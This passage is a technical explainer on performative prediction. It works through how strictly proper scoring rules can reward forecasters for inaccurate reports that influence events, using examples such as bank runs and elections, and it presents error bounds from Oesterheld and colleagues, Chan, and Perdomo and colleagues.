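Once the slope reaches 0.5, the forecaster no longer has any reason to report a probability other than 0 or 1. For each unit the report moves away from q, its error grows by 1 − α and the event's probability moves by α. The score depends on the squares of these changes, bending downwards in proportion to (1 − α)² and upwards in proportion to α², so its second derivative is 4α − 2. For slopes below 0.5 this is negative, so the score is concave and has a single peak. At exactly 0.5 the score is a straight line, which in the example rises by 0.02 for each 0.1 added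 to the report. Above 0.5 it bends upwards and is highest at 0 or 1.

A report can meet the condition and still score worst. Suppose the accurate forecast for an event is 0.5. That report earns the same score whether or not the event happens, so it meets the condition whatever the slope. It is the best report when the slope is 0.2 but the worst when the slope is 0.6. At the steeper slope, it scores 0.75, while a report of 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and scores 0.8 on average. A report of 0 does equally well because it lowers the probability to 0.2.

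In the table, the inaccuracy falls again at high slopes because the forecaster can't report more than 1 and its influence moves the event's probability closer to its report. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations covering all possible positions of the accurate forecast. The largest inaccuracy increased until the slope reached 0.5 and then declined. Someone who cares about the event still has reason to worry at a slope of 0.8, where the inaccuracy is small but the forecaster has raised the event's probability from 0.7 to 0.94.

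Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 1 can score best only if the event would then be certain, because the forecaster otherwise risks an infinite loss. At a slope of 0.4, the best report under this rule is about 0.848 and the resulting probability is 0.759, so the forecast is still off by nearly nine percentage points.

### More than two outcomes

With more outcomes, the best report strikes the same balance, but the forecaster can shift probability in several directions at once. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the general condition

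(p − f(p))ᵀg′(p) = g(p)ᵀf′(p).

Like g′(p), f′(p) is now a matrix, and it describes how each probability responds to each part of the report. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that it can multiply a matrix.

Suppose the accurate forecast for a three-candidate race is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the actual probabilities move a fifth of the way from there towards whatever the forecaster reports. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is about (0.556, 0.289, 0.156), and the resulting probabilities are about (0.511, 0.298, 0.191). The forecaster overstates the favourite's chances and understates those of both rivals. This shifts the report directly away from equal chances for all three candidates, where an accurate forecast would score lowest.

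### The forecaster as a trader

Bettors have the same incentive. Someone who already holds bets on an event will pay to make it more likely, even if that means placing more bets at bad odds. A forecaster scored by a strictly proper rule is in this position because its report determines the size of its bet.

The quadratic rule is equivalent to letting the forecaster trade shares that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The forecaster starts with 0.75 and no shares, at a price of 0.5. As the price rises, it can buy 0.02 shares for each increase of 0.01, and its report is the price at which it stops. A forecaster that stops at 0.7 has bought 0.4 shares for a total of 0.24, so it ends up with 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. These are the scores the quadratic rule gives for a report of 0.7. To report a probability below 0.5, the forecaster sells shares as the price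 falls.

This picture extends to all proper rules for two outcomes. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that each such rule is a weighted mixture of simple yes-or-no bets, one for every threshold between 0 and 1 (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). Reporting a probability above a threshold amounts to buying at that price. The weight on each threshold is the curvature g′, so g′ is also the number of shares on offer near that price. The number the forecaster holds, counting sales as negative, is its stake g. Under the quadratic rule, the number on offer is the same at every price, while under the logarithmic rule it grows as the price approaches 0 or 1.

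A trader who can't affect the event buys until the price equals the probability and then stops. Now give the trader the influence from the example, where 0.7 is accurate and the slope of f is 0.2. Going from 0.70 to 0.71 means buying another 0.02 shares at about 0.705 each. The purchase raises the event's probability to 0.702, so the trader loses about 0.00006 on the new shares. But the 0.4 shares it already owns gain 0.0008 in expected value. It keeps buying at a loss until the price reaches 0.767. By then it owns 0.533 shares, and what it would lose on the next small purchase equals what it would gain on its existing holding. Written as an equation, this is

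g′(p)(p − f(p)) = f′(p)g(p),

which is the condition for the best-scoring report again.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* uses the same mechanism to pay an expert who recommends an action. The principal sells the expert shares in her project at rising prices, and he buys until a share costs more than he thinks it is worth. Owning shares makes him want the project to succeed, so he recommends the action he thinks is best for her. This stake is useful because the shares pay out when the principal does well. Shares in a bank run, by contrast, pay out when the bank's depositors panic, and the newspaper that commissioned the forecast presumably does not want the forecaster to hold them.

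The trading picture also shows that a forecaster doesn't always want a more predictable outcome. Suppose the principal adds to the quadratic rule a free share that pays the forecaster an extra 1 if the event happens. The rule is still strictly proper, and the forecaster's best report doesn't change for an event it can't influence. But its stake is now 2p instead of 2p − 1, so with any report above 0 it wants the event to happen. If the accurate forecast is 0.3 and the slope of f is 0.2, the best report under the ordinary quadratic rule is 0.233, which makes the event less likely and the outcome more predictable. With the free share, the best report is 0.4, which raises the event's probability to 0.32 and makes the outcome less predictable. The forecaster pushes the event's probability towards values where the honest-score curve is higher. These values correspond to more predictable outcomes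 when the rule treats the event and its absence alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic rules do.

### The bank run

Under the quadratic rule, none of the three accurate forecasts of the bank run is the best report available. Those of 0.1 and 0.9 have an expected score of 0.91, and that of 0.6 has 0.76. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of one becomes

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946,

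and the expected score is also 0.946.

The score has a second, lower peak near the other end of the range. A forecast of about 0.031 leads to a 0.082 probability of a run and scores 0.922, which is better than any accurate forecast but worse than forecasting a run with probability 1. A forecaster that improved its answer through small adjustments might never find the higher peak. It would move down to 0.031 if it started from 0.1 and up to 1 if it started from 0.6 or 0.9, so the starting point would affect how likely the bank is to suffer a run.

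A forecaster that compares all possible reports chooses 1 because it scores best, not because the forecaster wants the bank to fail. With this f, reporting 1 brings the probability of a run to within 0.054 of certainty, while no report can reduce it below about 0.081. That small difference in how readers respond is enough to make the forecaster choose the report that makes a run likely.

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster seeking the best score won't report certainty but will still choose a report that makes a run likely. The best report is about 0.973, which leads to a run with probability 0.937. The forecast is off by only about four percentage points, but the result is nearly as bad for depositors as under the quadratic rule.

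### Chan's models of influence

The straight-line influence function is one of two models that Chan studied the year before Oesterheld and colleagues published their general treatment. In this model, which Chan calls drift, the event has probability q before anyone hears the forecast, and a forecast of p then moves that probability part of the way towards p, to αp + (1 − α)q. For example, a prediction of high inflation may lead people to buy goods before prices rise, which pushes prices up.

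In the other model, reversion, extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain. If a forecaster announces that a candidate is almost sure to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home, and the race becomes closer. The probability after the forecast is

f(p) = q − 4(q − 0.5)(p − 0.5)².

A forecast of 0.5 leaves the probability at q, and a forecast of either 0 or 1 moves it all the way to 0.5.

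For symmetric rules, which treat the event and its absence alike, Chan proves that under both models a forecaster reporting q can always improve the score by slightly changing the report, if q lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is not 0.5. The proof for drift assumes that the forecast has some influence.

The direction of the error depends on the model. Under drift, the forecaster reports more than q when q is above 0.5 and less than q when it is below. Under reversion, it does the opposite. The forecaster still gains more if the likelier outcome happens, but a bold forecast would now make that outcome less likely, so the forecaster moves its report towards 0.5. Chan found these patterns numerically by trying 500 evenly spaced reports under three strictly proper rules (quadratic, logarithmic and spherical), with various penalties for failing an audit. Under reversion, the quadratic and spherical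 rules kept reports closer to q than the logarithmic rule did. Under drift, no rule kept reports closest for every q. A principal who doesn't know how people will react therefore has little basis for choosing among the three.

By Chan's standard, a forecast is honest if it matches the probability before the forecast, q, but it is accurate only if it matches the probability afterwards. Under drift the two standards agree, because a forecast of q leaves the probability at q. Under reversion they differ. If q is 0.7, publishing 0.7 reduces the probability to 0.668, so a forecast that meets Chan's standard is already wrong when readers see it. The accurate forecast is about 0.675. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as manipulation, since an expert cannot avoid influencing the event if every forecast changes its probability.

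In this example, the best-scoring report under the quadratic rule without audits is about 0.648, and the resulting probability is 0.683. The report is too low by either standard, by 0.052 under Chan's and by 0.035 as a forecast of what will happen given that report.

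## Why no choice of strictly proper rule removes the gap

The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules can all reward inaccurate reports when a forecast influences the event. But every strictly convex honest-score curve G gives a strictly proper rule, so a principal has infinitely many others to choose from and might hope that one of them makes the accurate report score best.

Earlier work on performative prediction showed that optimal and stable models can differ for a given loss function, but not whether another scoring rule could prevent this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme case under squared loss. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, like the outbreak that a government prevents whenever the forecast is above 1/2. A prediction of exactly 1/2 has the lowest loss, but no prediction is stable. Oesterheld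 and colleagues prove that no scoring rule prevents such differences for every influence function.

### A counterexample for every rule

Their Proposition 1 applies to every strictly proper rule and every forecast p* that gives each outcome a positive probability. For any such rule and forecast, there is an influence function f for which p* is the only accurate forecast, yet some other report p′ scores higher.

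The principal chooses the rule first, and the f for which it fails can depend on her choice. The proposition does not imply that forecasters misreport under every f. If f is constant, for example, the accurate report is always best. The proposition also does not settle whether every rule could fail for the same f.

The f in the proposition has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so the forecaster could easily find p* by repeatedly correcting its forecast, but it still scores higher by reporting something else.

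The proof begins with f(p) = p, an event that takes on whatever probability the forecaster announces. Every report is then accurate, and a report p has an expected score of G(p). Because G is strictly convex, G(p*) is lower than the average of G at two points equally far on either side of p*, so G is higher than G(p*) at one or both of those points. Under the quadratic rule with p* = 0.6, for example, G is 0.75 at 0.5, 0.76 at 0.6 and 0.79 at 0.7. The average of the two outer values is 0.77, which is higher than G(0.6). The forecaster would rather report 0.7 than 0.6, and would do better still with 1.

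Now pull f slightly towards p*:

f(p) = (1 − t)p + tp*, where t is a small positive number.

The slope of f is now 1 − t, and p* is the only accurate forecast, because f(p) − p = t(p* − p) is zero only there. Reporting p* still scores G(p*). The report p′ is no longer accurate, and its expected score falls to

G(p′) − t g(p′)(p′ − p*).

This changes continuously with t, so p′ still scores more than p* if t is small enough, which proves the proposition. The formula also shows that p′ scores more as long as t is less than [G(p′) − G(p*)] / [g(p′)(p′ − p*)].

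With p* = 0.6 and t = 0.1, the slope of f is 0.9. A report of 1 leads to a probability of 0.96 and scores 0.96 under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.76 for the accurate report. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 1 risks an infinite loss, so the proof uses a p′ strictly between 0 and 1. A report of 0.95 leads to a probability of 0.915 and scores about −0.30, compared with −0.67 for the accurate report. The table gives these reports' scores for other slopes.

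| Slope of f | Quadratic, report 0.6 | Quadratic, report 1 | Logarithmic, report 0.6 | Logarithmic, report 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | −0.673 | −0.199 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.96 | −0.673 | −0.302 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.673 | −0.508 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.673 | −0.714 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.673 | −0.920 |

The extreme reports no longer beat the accurate one once the slope falls to 0.4 under the quadratic rule, or about 0.54 under the logarithmic rule. Milder misreports still beat it at lower slopes. At a slope of 0.3, for example, the best report under the quadratic rule is 0.675.

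The proof also covers cases that the earlier condition for a best-scoring report does not settle. It works for curves with kinks. It also works where the forecaster has no stake in the event, as at 0.5 under the quadratic rule, by using a slope close enough to 1.

### How often the accurate report scores best

A slope near 1 means that the event's probability changes by almost as much as the forecast does. This is unusual, so Oesterheld and colleagues also ask how common the problem is. In their Theorem 2, the principal first fixes a strictly proper rule with a smooth curve, and f is then drawn at random. Under mild assumptions about the distribution of f, the probability is zero that any report strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and best-scoring.

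With two outcomes, the earlier condition allows this only where g(p) = 0 or f′(p) = 0. The theorem holds because either would be a coincidence.

A strictly convex curve has at most one lowest point, so g is zero at no more than one report, which depends only on the rule and not on f. For the quadratic rule, that report is 0.5, which is accurate only if f(0.5) = 0.5. If f(0.5) has a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals 0.5 is zero.

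The other coincidence is harder to exclude because it could happen at any report. It requires f(p) = p and f′(p) = 0 at the same p, which is two equations in one unknown. As p goes from 0 to 1, the point (f(p) − p, f′(p)) traces a curve in the plane, and the coincidence happens only if this curve passes through the origin. A smooth random curve almost never passes through a point chosen in advance. *A general expression for the distribution of the maximum* (Azaïs and Wschebor, 2018) gives the general principle as Bulinskaya's lemma, which states that a smooth random function almost surely never takes a given value if it has more output dimensions than input dimensions and its values have a bounded probability density.

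The assumptions of Theorem 2 let us apply this lemma. The function f must have two continuous derivatives so that the curve in the plane is smooth. A jagged continuous curve can fill a square, and such a curve would be likely to pass through the origin. The pair f(p) and f′(p) must also have a bounded joint density, so that no single combination of values has a positive probability. A 10 per cent chance that readers ignore the forecast would violate this condition. The function f would be constant with that probability, and the accurate report would be best whenever it was.

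A simple family of influence functions meets these assumptions. Let f be a straight line whose accurate forecast p* is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and whose slope is drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 can be best only if p* is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero. Oesterheld and colleagues give a less restrictive example. They draw smooth random curves from a Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal, and keep only the curves that stay between 0 and 1.

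With n outcomes, the condition that f be level becomes the requirement that its matrix of derivatives be singular. The forecaster could then change its report slightly in some direction without changing the resulting probabilities, to a first approximation. A report takes n − 1 numbers to specify and a direction takes n − 2, so there are 2n − 3 unknowns. Accuracy imposes n − 1 equations, and the lack of any effect in that direction imposes another n − 1, for a total of 2n − 2, always one more than the number of unknowns. A race between three candidates, for example, gives four equations in three unknowns.

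Errors can be small even when the probability of exact accuracy is zero. If the accurate forecast is 0.501 and f has a slope of 0.2, the best report under the quadratic rule is about 0.5013. This differs from the resulting probability by less than 0.0003, which is negligible. How large the error can become depends on the curvature of the rule.

### Where the accurate report can still be best

Both results leave out forecasts of certainty. Suppose every depositor withdraws after reading that a bank run is certain, so that f(1) = 1. A report of 1 is then accurate and earns the highest possible score under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. The forecaster therefore has a strong incentive to make this report, even though it causes the bank to fail.

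More generally, a strictly convex curve on the interval from 0 to 1 is highest at an endpoint. If the report at that endpoint is accurate, no other report can score higher, but an accurate report at the other endpoint can be outscored. Take the quadratic rule with a free share that pays an extra 1 if the event happens, and let f(p) = 0.9p. The only accurate forecast is 0, which scores 1. But reporting 1 raises the event's probability to 0.9 and scores 1.8 on average.

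The density assumption also excludes influence functions that are flat near an accurate forecast. Such functions are plausible, because people may ignore small differences between forecasts and react only when a forecast crosses a threshold. In the earlier example where depositors all panic once the forecast reaches 0.5, the accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.91 under the quadratic rule, and no other forecast scores higher.

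But flatness near the accurate forecast protects it only against nearby reports. Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.4, and that any forecast of 0.45 or more leads the authorities to take measures that rule it out. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, which scores 0.76 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 0.45 scores about 0.80 because the event then cannot happen, so the forecaster does better by giving a false warning that is off by 0.45. The public may well be glad of this warning, but a forecaster could raise their score in the same way by crossing a threshold that makes a harmful event certain.

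### A principal who already knows the answer

A principal who knew the accurate forecast, p*, could choose a strictly proper rule that makes p* the best report. Suppose p* is 0.7 and she knows that f is a straight line with a slope of 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster that reports 0.7 has a stake of 0.4 in the event, meaning it scores 0.4 more if the event happens than if it doesn't. The principal can cancel this stake by deducting 0.4 from the score whenever the event happens. The rule remains strictly proper because the deduction does not depend on the report. The deduction moves the lowest point of G from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes 0.7 the best report.

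If f is a straight line with slope α and the forecaster's report differs from p* by d, its score under such a centred quadratic rule is (1 − 2α)d² lower than the score for p*. The accurate report is therefore best if the slope is below 1/2 and worst if it is above. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a machine learning example with the same threshold. With suitable constants, the loss in that example is this centred quadratic score with its sign reversed. Repeated retraining stops converging when the data's response to the model reaches a certain strength, and above half that strength the stable model has the highest loss. The paper treats this as a reason to stop aiming for stability. A principal who wants accuracy would conclude the opposite, because the stable report is the accurate one and its low score is a fault in the payment.

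When f is not a straight line, a slope below 1/2 at p* guarantees only that the accurate report scores higher than nearby reports. In the bank-run example, f has a slope of 0.4 at the accurate forecast of 0.1. If the principal chooses G(p) = (p − 0.1)², a report of 0.1 scores 0, the accurate report of 0.9 scores 0.64, and a report of 1 scores about 0.71. Placing the lowest point of G at 0.1 removes the forecaster's stake there, but it also gives 0.1 the lowest score of the three accurate forecasts.

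Other choices of G work for steeper straight lines. With G(p) = (p − p*)ᵏ, where k is an even number, the accurate report is best for any positive slope below 1 − 1/k. For k = 12 the limit is about 0.917. So if p* is 0.6, this rule works at a slope of 0.9, where the quadratic and logarithmic rules failed, but it fails at 0.95. The order of choices in Proposition 1 therefore matters. A principal who knows a straight-line f with slope below 1 can find a strictly proper rule that works for it, but someone who knows her rule can always find an f for which it fails. The k = 12 rule also gives a forecaster very little reason to be accurate, since reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 at a slope of 0.9 loses less than a trillionth of a point.

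A principal who knew p* would not need to ask for a forecast. An approximate guess would help somewhat, but she would need to have it before hiring a forecaster. For example, if she believed that the accurate forecast was 0.65 when it was really 0.7, centring the quadratic rule on her guess would reduce the error from 0.053 to 0.013 at a slope of 0.2.

### Giving up strict propriety

A principal cannot avoid this problem by choosing a rule that is not strictly proper, if the rule must work for every influence function. The possible influence functions include the constant ones, where the event has some probability q whatever the forecaster reports. A rule that makes only accurate reports best must do so in these cases too, so for every q its expected score must be highest only at q. Such a rule is strictly proper by definition, and Proposition 1 then gives an influence function f for which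 it fails.

An improper rule can work if the principal knows enough about f. Suppose she knows that f is a straight line with slope 0.2 but doesn't know where the accurate forecast lies. She can use the quadratic rule and subtract 0.2(p − 0.5)², which penalizes forecasts far from 0.5. This penalty exactly cancels the forecaster's gain from changing the event's probability, so the accurate report is best wherever it lies. More generally, she can subtract αG(p) from any smooth strictly proper rule when f has a known constant slope α between 0 and 1.

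If she is wrong about the slope and the forecast has no influence after all, a forecaster that believes 0.7 will report 0.667 under this rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had shown that regularisation, a standard machine-learning technique that adds a penalty to the loss, can bring optimal and stable models closer together. Oesterheld and colleagues object that a regularised scoring rule no longer rewards honesty about events that the forecaster can't influence.

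Paying the forecaster the same amount whatever it reports removes its stake in the event, but also its reason to be accurate. Chan adds an audit to this fixed payment, with an expected penalty that is zero only if the report matches the true probability, so the forecaster does best by reporting that probability. The incentive comes entirely from the audit, which works only if the auditor can detect how far the report was from the truth. Chan acknowledges that this assumes knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

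Adding an audit to a strictly proper rule does not remove the gap either, however large the penalty. Near the true probability, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small enough misreport incurs almost no penalty. In the example where 0.7 is accurate and the slope is 0.2, an expected penalty equal to the squared error reduces the best quadratic report from 0.767 to 0.725. A penalty ten times as large reduces it to about 0.704.

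Making G flat would remove the forecaster's incentive to make the event more predictable, because an accurate forecast would earn the same expected score whatever its probability. But it would also remove the incentive to be honest. Under a proper rule with a flat G, every tangent to G is the same horizontal line, so every report strictly between 0 and 1 earns the same payment whether or not the event happens.

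Improper rules cannot remove the gap either. Suppose the principal pays 1 − p for a report of p, plus another 1 if the event happens. Honest reports then have an expected score of 1 at every probability, but a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 can expect 1.7 by reporting 0. Every rule that gives honest reports the same expected score at every probability creates an incentive to misreport, unless it pays a constant amount for all reports strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not the event happens. If some such report p pays more when the event happens, a forecaster whose belief is above p can expect more by reporting p than by being honest. If it pays less when the event happens, the same is true of a forecaster whose belief is below p.

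The reader also suggested that flattening might be possible if the principal scored forecasts in batches. Boeken and colleagues, who prove a similar impossibility result for conditional forecasts, later developed a method along these lines. The principal estimates how predictable the outcomes were and removes that part of the score. She needs several outcomes produced by the same forecast to do this, because one doesn't give her enough information.

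## Bounding the error by the curvature of the rule

Best-scoring reports are rarely exactly accurate, and in the examples so far their errors under the quadratic rule have ranged from less than 0.0003 to 0.45. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error for any smooth influence function. To use it, the principal needs to know how strongly the outcome responds to the report, but not what the accurate forecast is.

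### The limit and its proof

Their Theorem 3 applies to any best-scoring report p at which f and g have derivatives and the curvature g′(p) is positive. For two outcomes it gives

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p).

The inaccuracy is therefore at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times the size of its stake in the event, divided by the curvature of the honest-score curve.

For a report strictly between 0 and 1, the earlier condition for a best-scoring report already implies this, with the two sides equal. That condition can fail at 0 and 1, so Oesterheld and colleagues use an argument that covers every report. They consider moving the report slightly from p towards f(p), the probability that p causes. The forecaster can always do this, even from 0 or 1, because f(p) is also between 0 and 1. If p is a best-scoring report, the move can't raise the score.

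As the report rises, the score changes at the rate g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p). Multiplying by f(p) − p gives the rate of change for a move towards f(p), which must be zero or negative:

g′(p)(f(p) − p)² + f′(p)g(p)(f(p) − p) ≤ 0.

The first term is the gain from greater accuracy, and it is never negative. The second term must therefore be a loss at least as large. This loss arises because the move shifts the event's probability toward the outcome that gives the forecaster a lower score. It is at most |f′(p)| × |g(p)| × |f(p) − p|. Dividing the gain and this bound by g′(p)|f(p) − p| gives the theorem.

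When the best report is 0 or 1, the error can be well below the limit. If the accurate forecast is 0.7 and f is a straight line with slope 0.4, the best report under the quadratic rule is 1, and the event's probability becomes 0.82. The limit is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2, and the error is 0.18. With a slope of 0.8, the limit is 0.4, but the error is only 0.06. In both cases the forecaster reports 1 because the score is still rising there and no higher report is possible.

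The same argument works with more outcomes, because the straight line from p to f(p) stays within the set of possible reports. The strength of influence is the largest factor by which f stretches a small change in the report. The size of g is the length of the gradient after subtracting the average of its entries, so that only differences between outcomes count. The curvature is the smallest curvature of G in any direction.

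A principal who doesn't know the slope of f at the report can use the Lipschitz constant L instead, but this gives a weaker limit on the error. For the bank run, L is about 1.25, so the limit under the quadratic rule is 0.625, which is almost useless. The slope of f at the best report, which is 1, is only 0.265, and this gives a limit of 0.13. The actual error is 0.054.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

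For a fixed L, the limit depends on the ratio |g|/g′. This ratio is |p − 0.5| for the quadratic rule and p(1 − p) × |ln(p/(1 − p))| for the logarithmic rule. Each ratio has the same value at p and 1 − p.

| Report | \|g\|/g′, quadratic | \|g\|/g′, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| 0.824 | 0.324 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.198 |
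| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.045 |

The quadratic ratio is largest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.5, so the error is at most L/2. The logarithmic ratio is largest near 0.176 and 0.824, so the error is at most about 0.22L. Oesterheld and colleagues give this figure as 0.316L because they measure distance between pairs of probabilities. If each change of 0.1 in the report moves the event's probability by at most 0.02, a forecast can be off by up to 0.10 under the quadratic rule and up to about 0.045 under the logarithmic rule.

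Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster's stake grows without limit as its report approaches 1, but the curvature grows faster, so the ratio of stake to curvature falls back towards zero. The quadratic rule has the same curvature everywhere, so its ratio keeps growing with the stake.

After receiving a report, the principal can often narrow the range further. If L is 0.2 and the report is 0.9, the actual probability is within 0.08 of the report under the quadratic rule and within 0.04 under the logarithmic rule. A best-scoring report of 0.5 is exactly accurate under either rule, provided f is smooth there. If she knows the slope of f at the report, she can correct any report strictly between 0 and 1, even without knowing the accurate forecast. For example, if the slope is 0.2 at a report of 0.767 under the quadratic rule, she subtracts 0.2 × 0.267 to get the actual probability, 0.713.

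Small errors in probability can matter a lot when the event is nearly certain. Suppose the accurate forecast is 0.99 and the slope of f is 0.2. The best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.9958, and the event's probability becomes about 0.9912. The error is less than half a percentage point, but the forecaster has reported a 0.42 per cent chance that the event won't happen when the real chance is 0.88 per cent, so someone using the forecast to insure against that outcome would underestimate the risk by about half.

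Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also measure errors under the logarithmic rule in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where such differences are visible. They find that the errors remain large on this scale when the accurate forecast is close to 0 or 1. They do not plot these errors for the quadratic rule. The best report under that rule is often exactly 0 or 1 (it is 1 in the example above), which makes the error in log odds infinite. They consider the logarithmic rule's finite errors an advantage.

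### Why more curvature is not enough

The principal cannot reduce the error by scaling up the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the curvature of the honest-score curve 100 times as large, which increases the penalty for a given misreport, but it also makes the stake 100 times as large. The ratio between them is unchanged, so the forecaster chooses the same report as before. Paying more per point may still persuade it to work harder.

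The logarithmic rule has the same effect, but milder. At a report of 0.7, its curvature is 4.76, more than twice the quadratic rule's 2. But its stake is also more than twice as large, at 0.85 compared with 0.4, so its limit on the error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the quadratic rule's.

The stake can also change while the curvature stays the same. Adding a free share that pays 1 if the event happens changes the quadratic rule's stake from 2p − 1 to 2p. The ratio becomes p, so the largest possible error rises from L/2 to L. Deducting 0.4 if the event happens, instead of adding the share, makes the stake zero at 0.7. This helps if the accurate forecast is 0.7, but it raises the ratio at a report of 0 to 0.7. Among quadratic rules, the one whose stake is zero at 0.5 has the smallest worst-case limit.

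The bound therefore depends on the size of the stake relative to the curvature at the same report. Oesterheld and colleagues also state a cruder form of the theorem, which divides the largest stake at any report by the smallest curvature at any report. This form again gives L/2 for the quadratic rule, but it gives no limit for the logarithmic rule because the stake is unbounded.

For two outcomes, the cruder form of the bound cannot give a limit below L/2 under any rule. If the curvature is at least γ everywhere, the stake rises by at least γ as the report goes from 0 to 1, so its size must be at least γ/2 at one end or the other. To get a smaller limit, the principal has to use a rule whose stake and curvature grow together, such as the exponential rules that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, and compare the two at each report.

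### How far the report is from the accurate forecast

A principal may also want to know how far the report is from the forecast that would have been accurate. If L is below 1 there is exactly one accurate forecast, p*, and Theorem 4 limits the distance to it. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Because p* equals f(p*), the second distance is at most L|p − p*|. This gives

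|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| + L|p − p*|,

and therefore

|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L).

Combining this bound with Theorem 3 limits the report's distance from the accurate forecast to L/(2(1 − L)) for the quadratic rule and about 0.22L/(1 − L) for the logarithmic rule. In the example with an accurate forecast of 0.7 and a slope of 0.2, the quadratic report of 0.767 is inaccurate by 0.053. Dividing that by 0.8 gives 0.067, the report's exact distance from 0.7. If the slope is −0.2, the report of 0.671 is inaccurate by 0.034, and the same division gives a limit of 0.043. The report is only 0.029 from the accurate forecast because it moves the event's probability to the opposite side of 0.7.

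As L approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful. For the quadratic rule, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, when L is 2/3. A better proof would not fully solve this, because their Proposition 3 shows that for every strictly proper rule, some influence function with L below 1 puts the best-scoring report almost as far as possible from the only accurate forecast.

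Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the proof with a function whose only accurate forecast is 0.8. Below 0.8, f is a straight line with slope 0.97. Above 0.8 it is flat:

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.97(0.8 − p) if p < 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 if p ≥ 0.8.

A report of 0 leads to a probability of 0.8 − 0.776 = 0.024. Its expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.976, compared with 0.84 for the accurate report, and no other report does better, so the forecaster reports 0. This report is only 0.024 away from the probability it leads to, but 0.8 away from the only accurate forecast.

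| Report | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Distance from 0.8 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.8 | 0.976 |
| 0.4 | 0.412 | 0.012 | 0.4 | 0.758 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.800 |

With a slope so close to 1, almost any report below 0.8 nearly comes true. The forecaster can therefore choose the outcome that gives it the best score and lose only a little for being wrong. Dividing the actual inaccuracy by 1 − L still gives the exact distance, 0.024/0.03 = 0.8. But Theorem 3 only guarantees that the inaccuracy is at most 0.485, and dividing that by 0.03 gives a bound of about 16, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

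The general proof uses the fact that a strictly convex honest-score curve must be higher near at least one end than throughout the middle. The construction puts the accurate forecast near the opposite end, with a slope just below 1 in between. For example, if the accurate forecast is 0.99 and the slope below it is 0.999, a report of 0 still gets the best quadratic score, and it is off by less than 0.001.

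This is a problem for a principal who asks only questions with one accurate forecast and acceptable consequences. Take the mirror image of the example and suppose the event is a bank run. The only accurate forecast is 0.2, but the report with the highest expected quadratic score is 1, which raises the probability of a run to 0.976. The forecaster's record would then look almost perfect. To know that the question was safe, the principal would have to know that L was well below 1, not just that the accurate forecast was unique.

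### The earlier bound from performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had already limited the distance between stable and optimal models in their 2020 paper. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates their result as

distance ≤ 2L_z ε / γ.

As before, ε is the strength of the data's response and γ is the curvature of the loss. L_z measures how much the loss can change when the data change. The result comes from comparing two effects. If the data stayed as they are under the stable model, switching to the optimal model would increase the loss by at least γ/2 times the square of the distance between the two models. The change in the data must offset this increase, and it can reduce the loss by at most L_z ε times that distance.

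For a single probability forecast, the response ε is L. Since the outcome is either 0 or 1, L_z is the largest difference between the scores for the two outcomes, which is the forecaster's largest stake. Under the quadratic rule, L_z is 1 and γ is 2, so the distance between the best-scoring report and any accurate forecast is at most L. This bound is weaker than Theorem 4 when L is below 0.5 and stronger when L is above it. In the example with a slope of 0.97, it gives a limit of 0.97 instead of 16, which is still hardly informative because the distance can't exceed 1.

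For the logarithmic rule, the earlier result gives no limit on the error because the stake is unbounded. Theorem 4 gives a limit of about 0.22L/(1 − L) because it compares the stake with the curvature at the same report. Oesterheld and colleagues use this comparison because it lets them make the limit as small as they like for two outcomes by choosing an exponential rule. They measure the response of the outcome by straight-line distance, whereas the earlier paper used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability that must be moved, weighted by how far it moves. For two outcomes, both distances give the same L.

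The earlier paper did not bound the inaccuracy |p − f(p)|. This quantity has no direct meaning in the paper's general setting, because a model's parameters are not probabilities, so we cannot subtract the resulting data from them.

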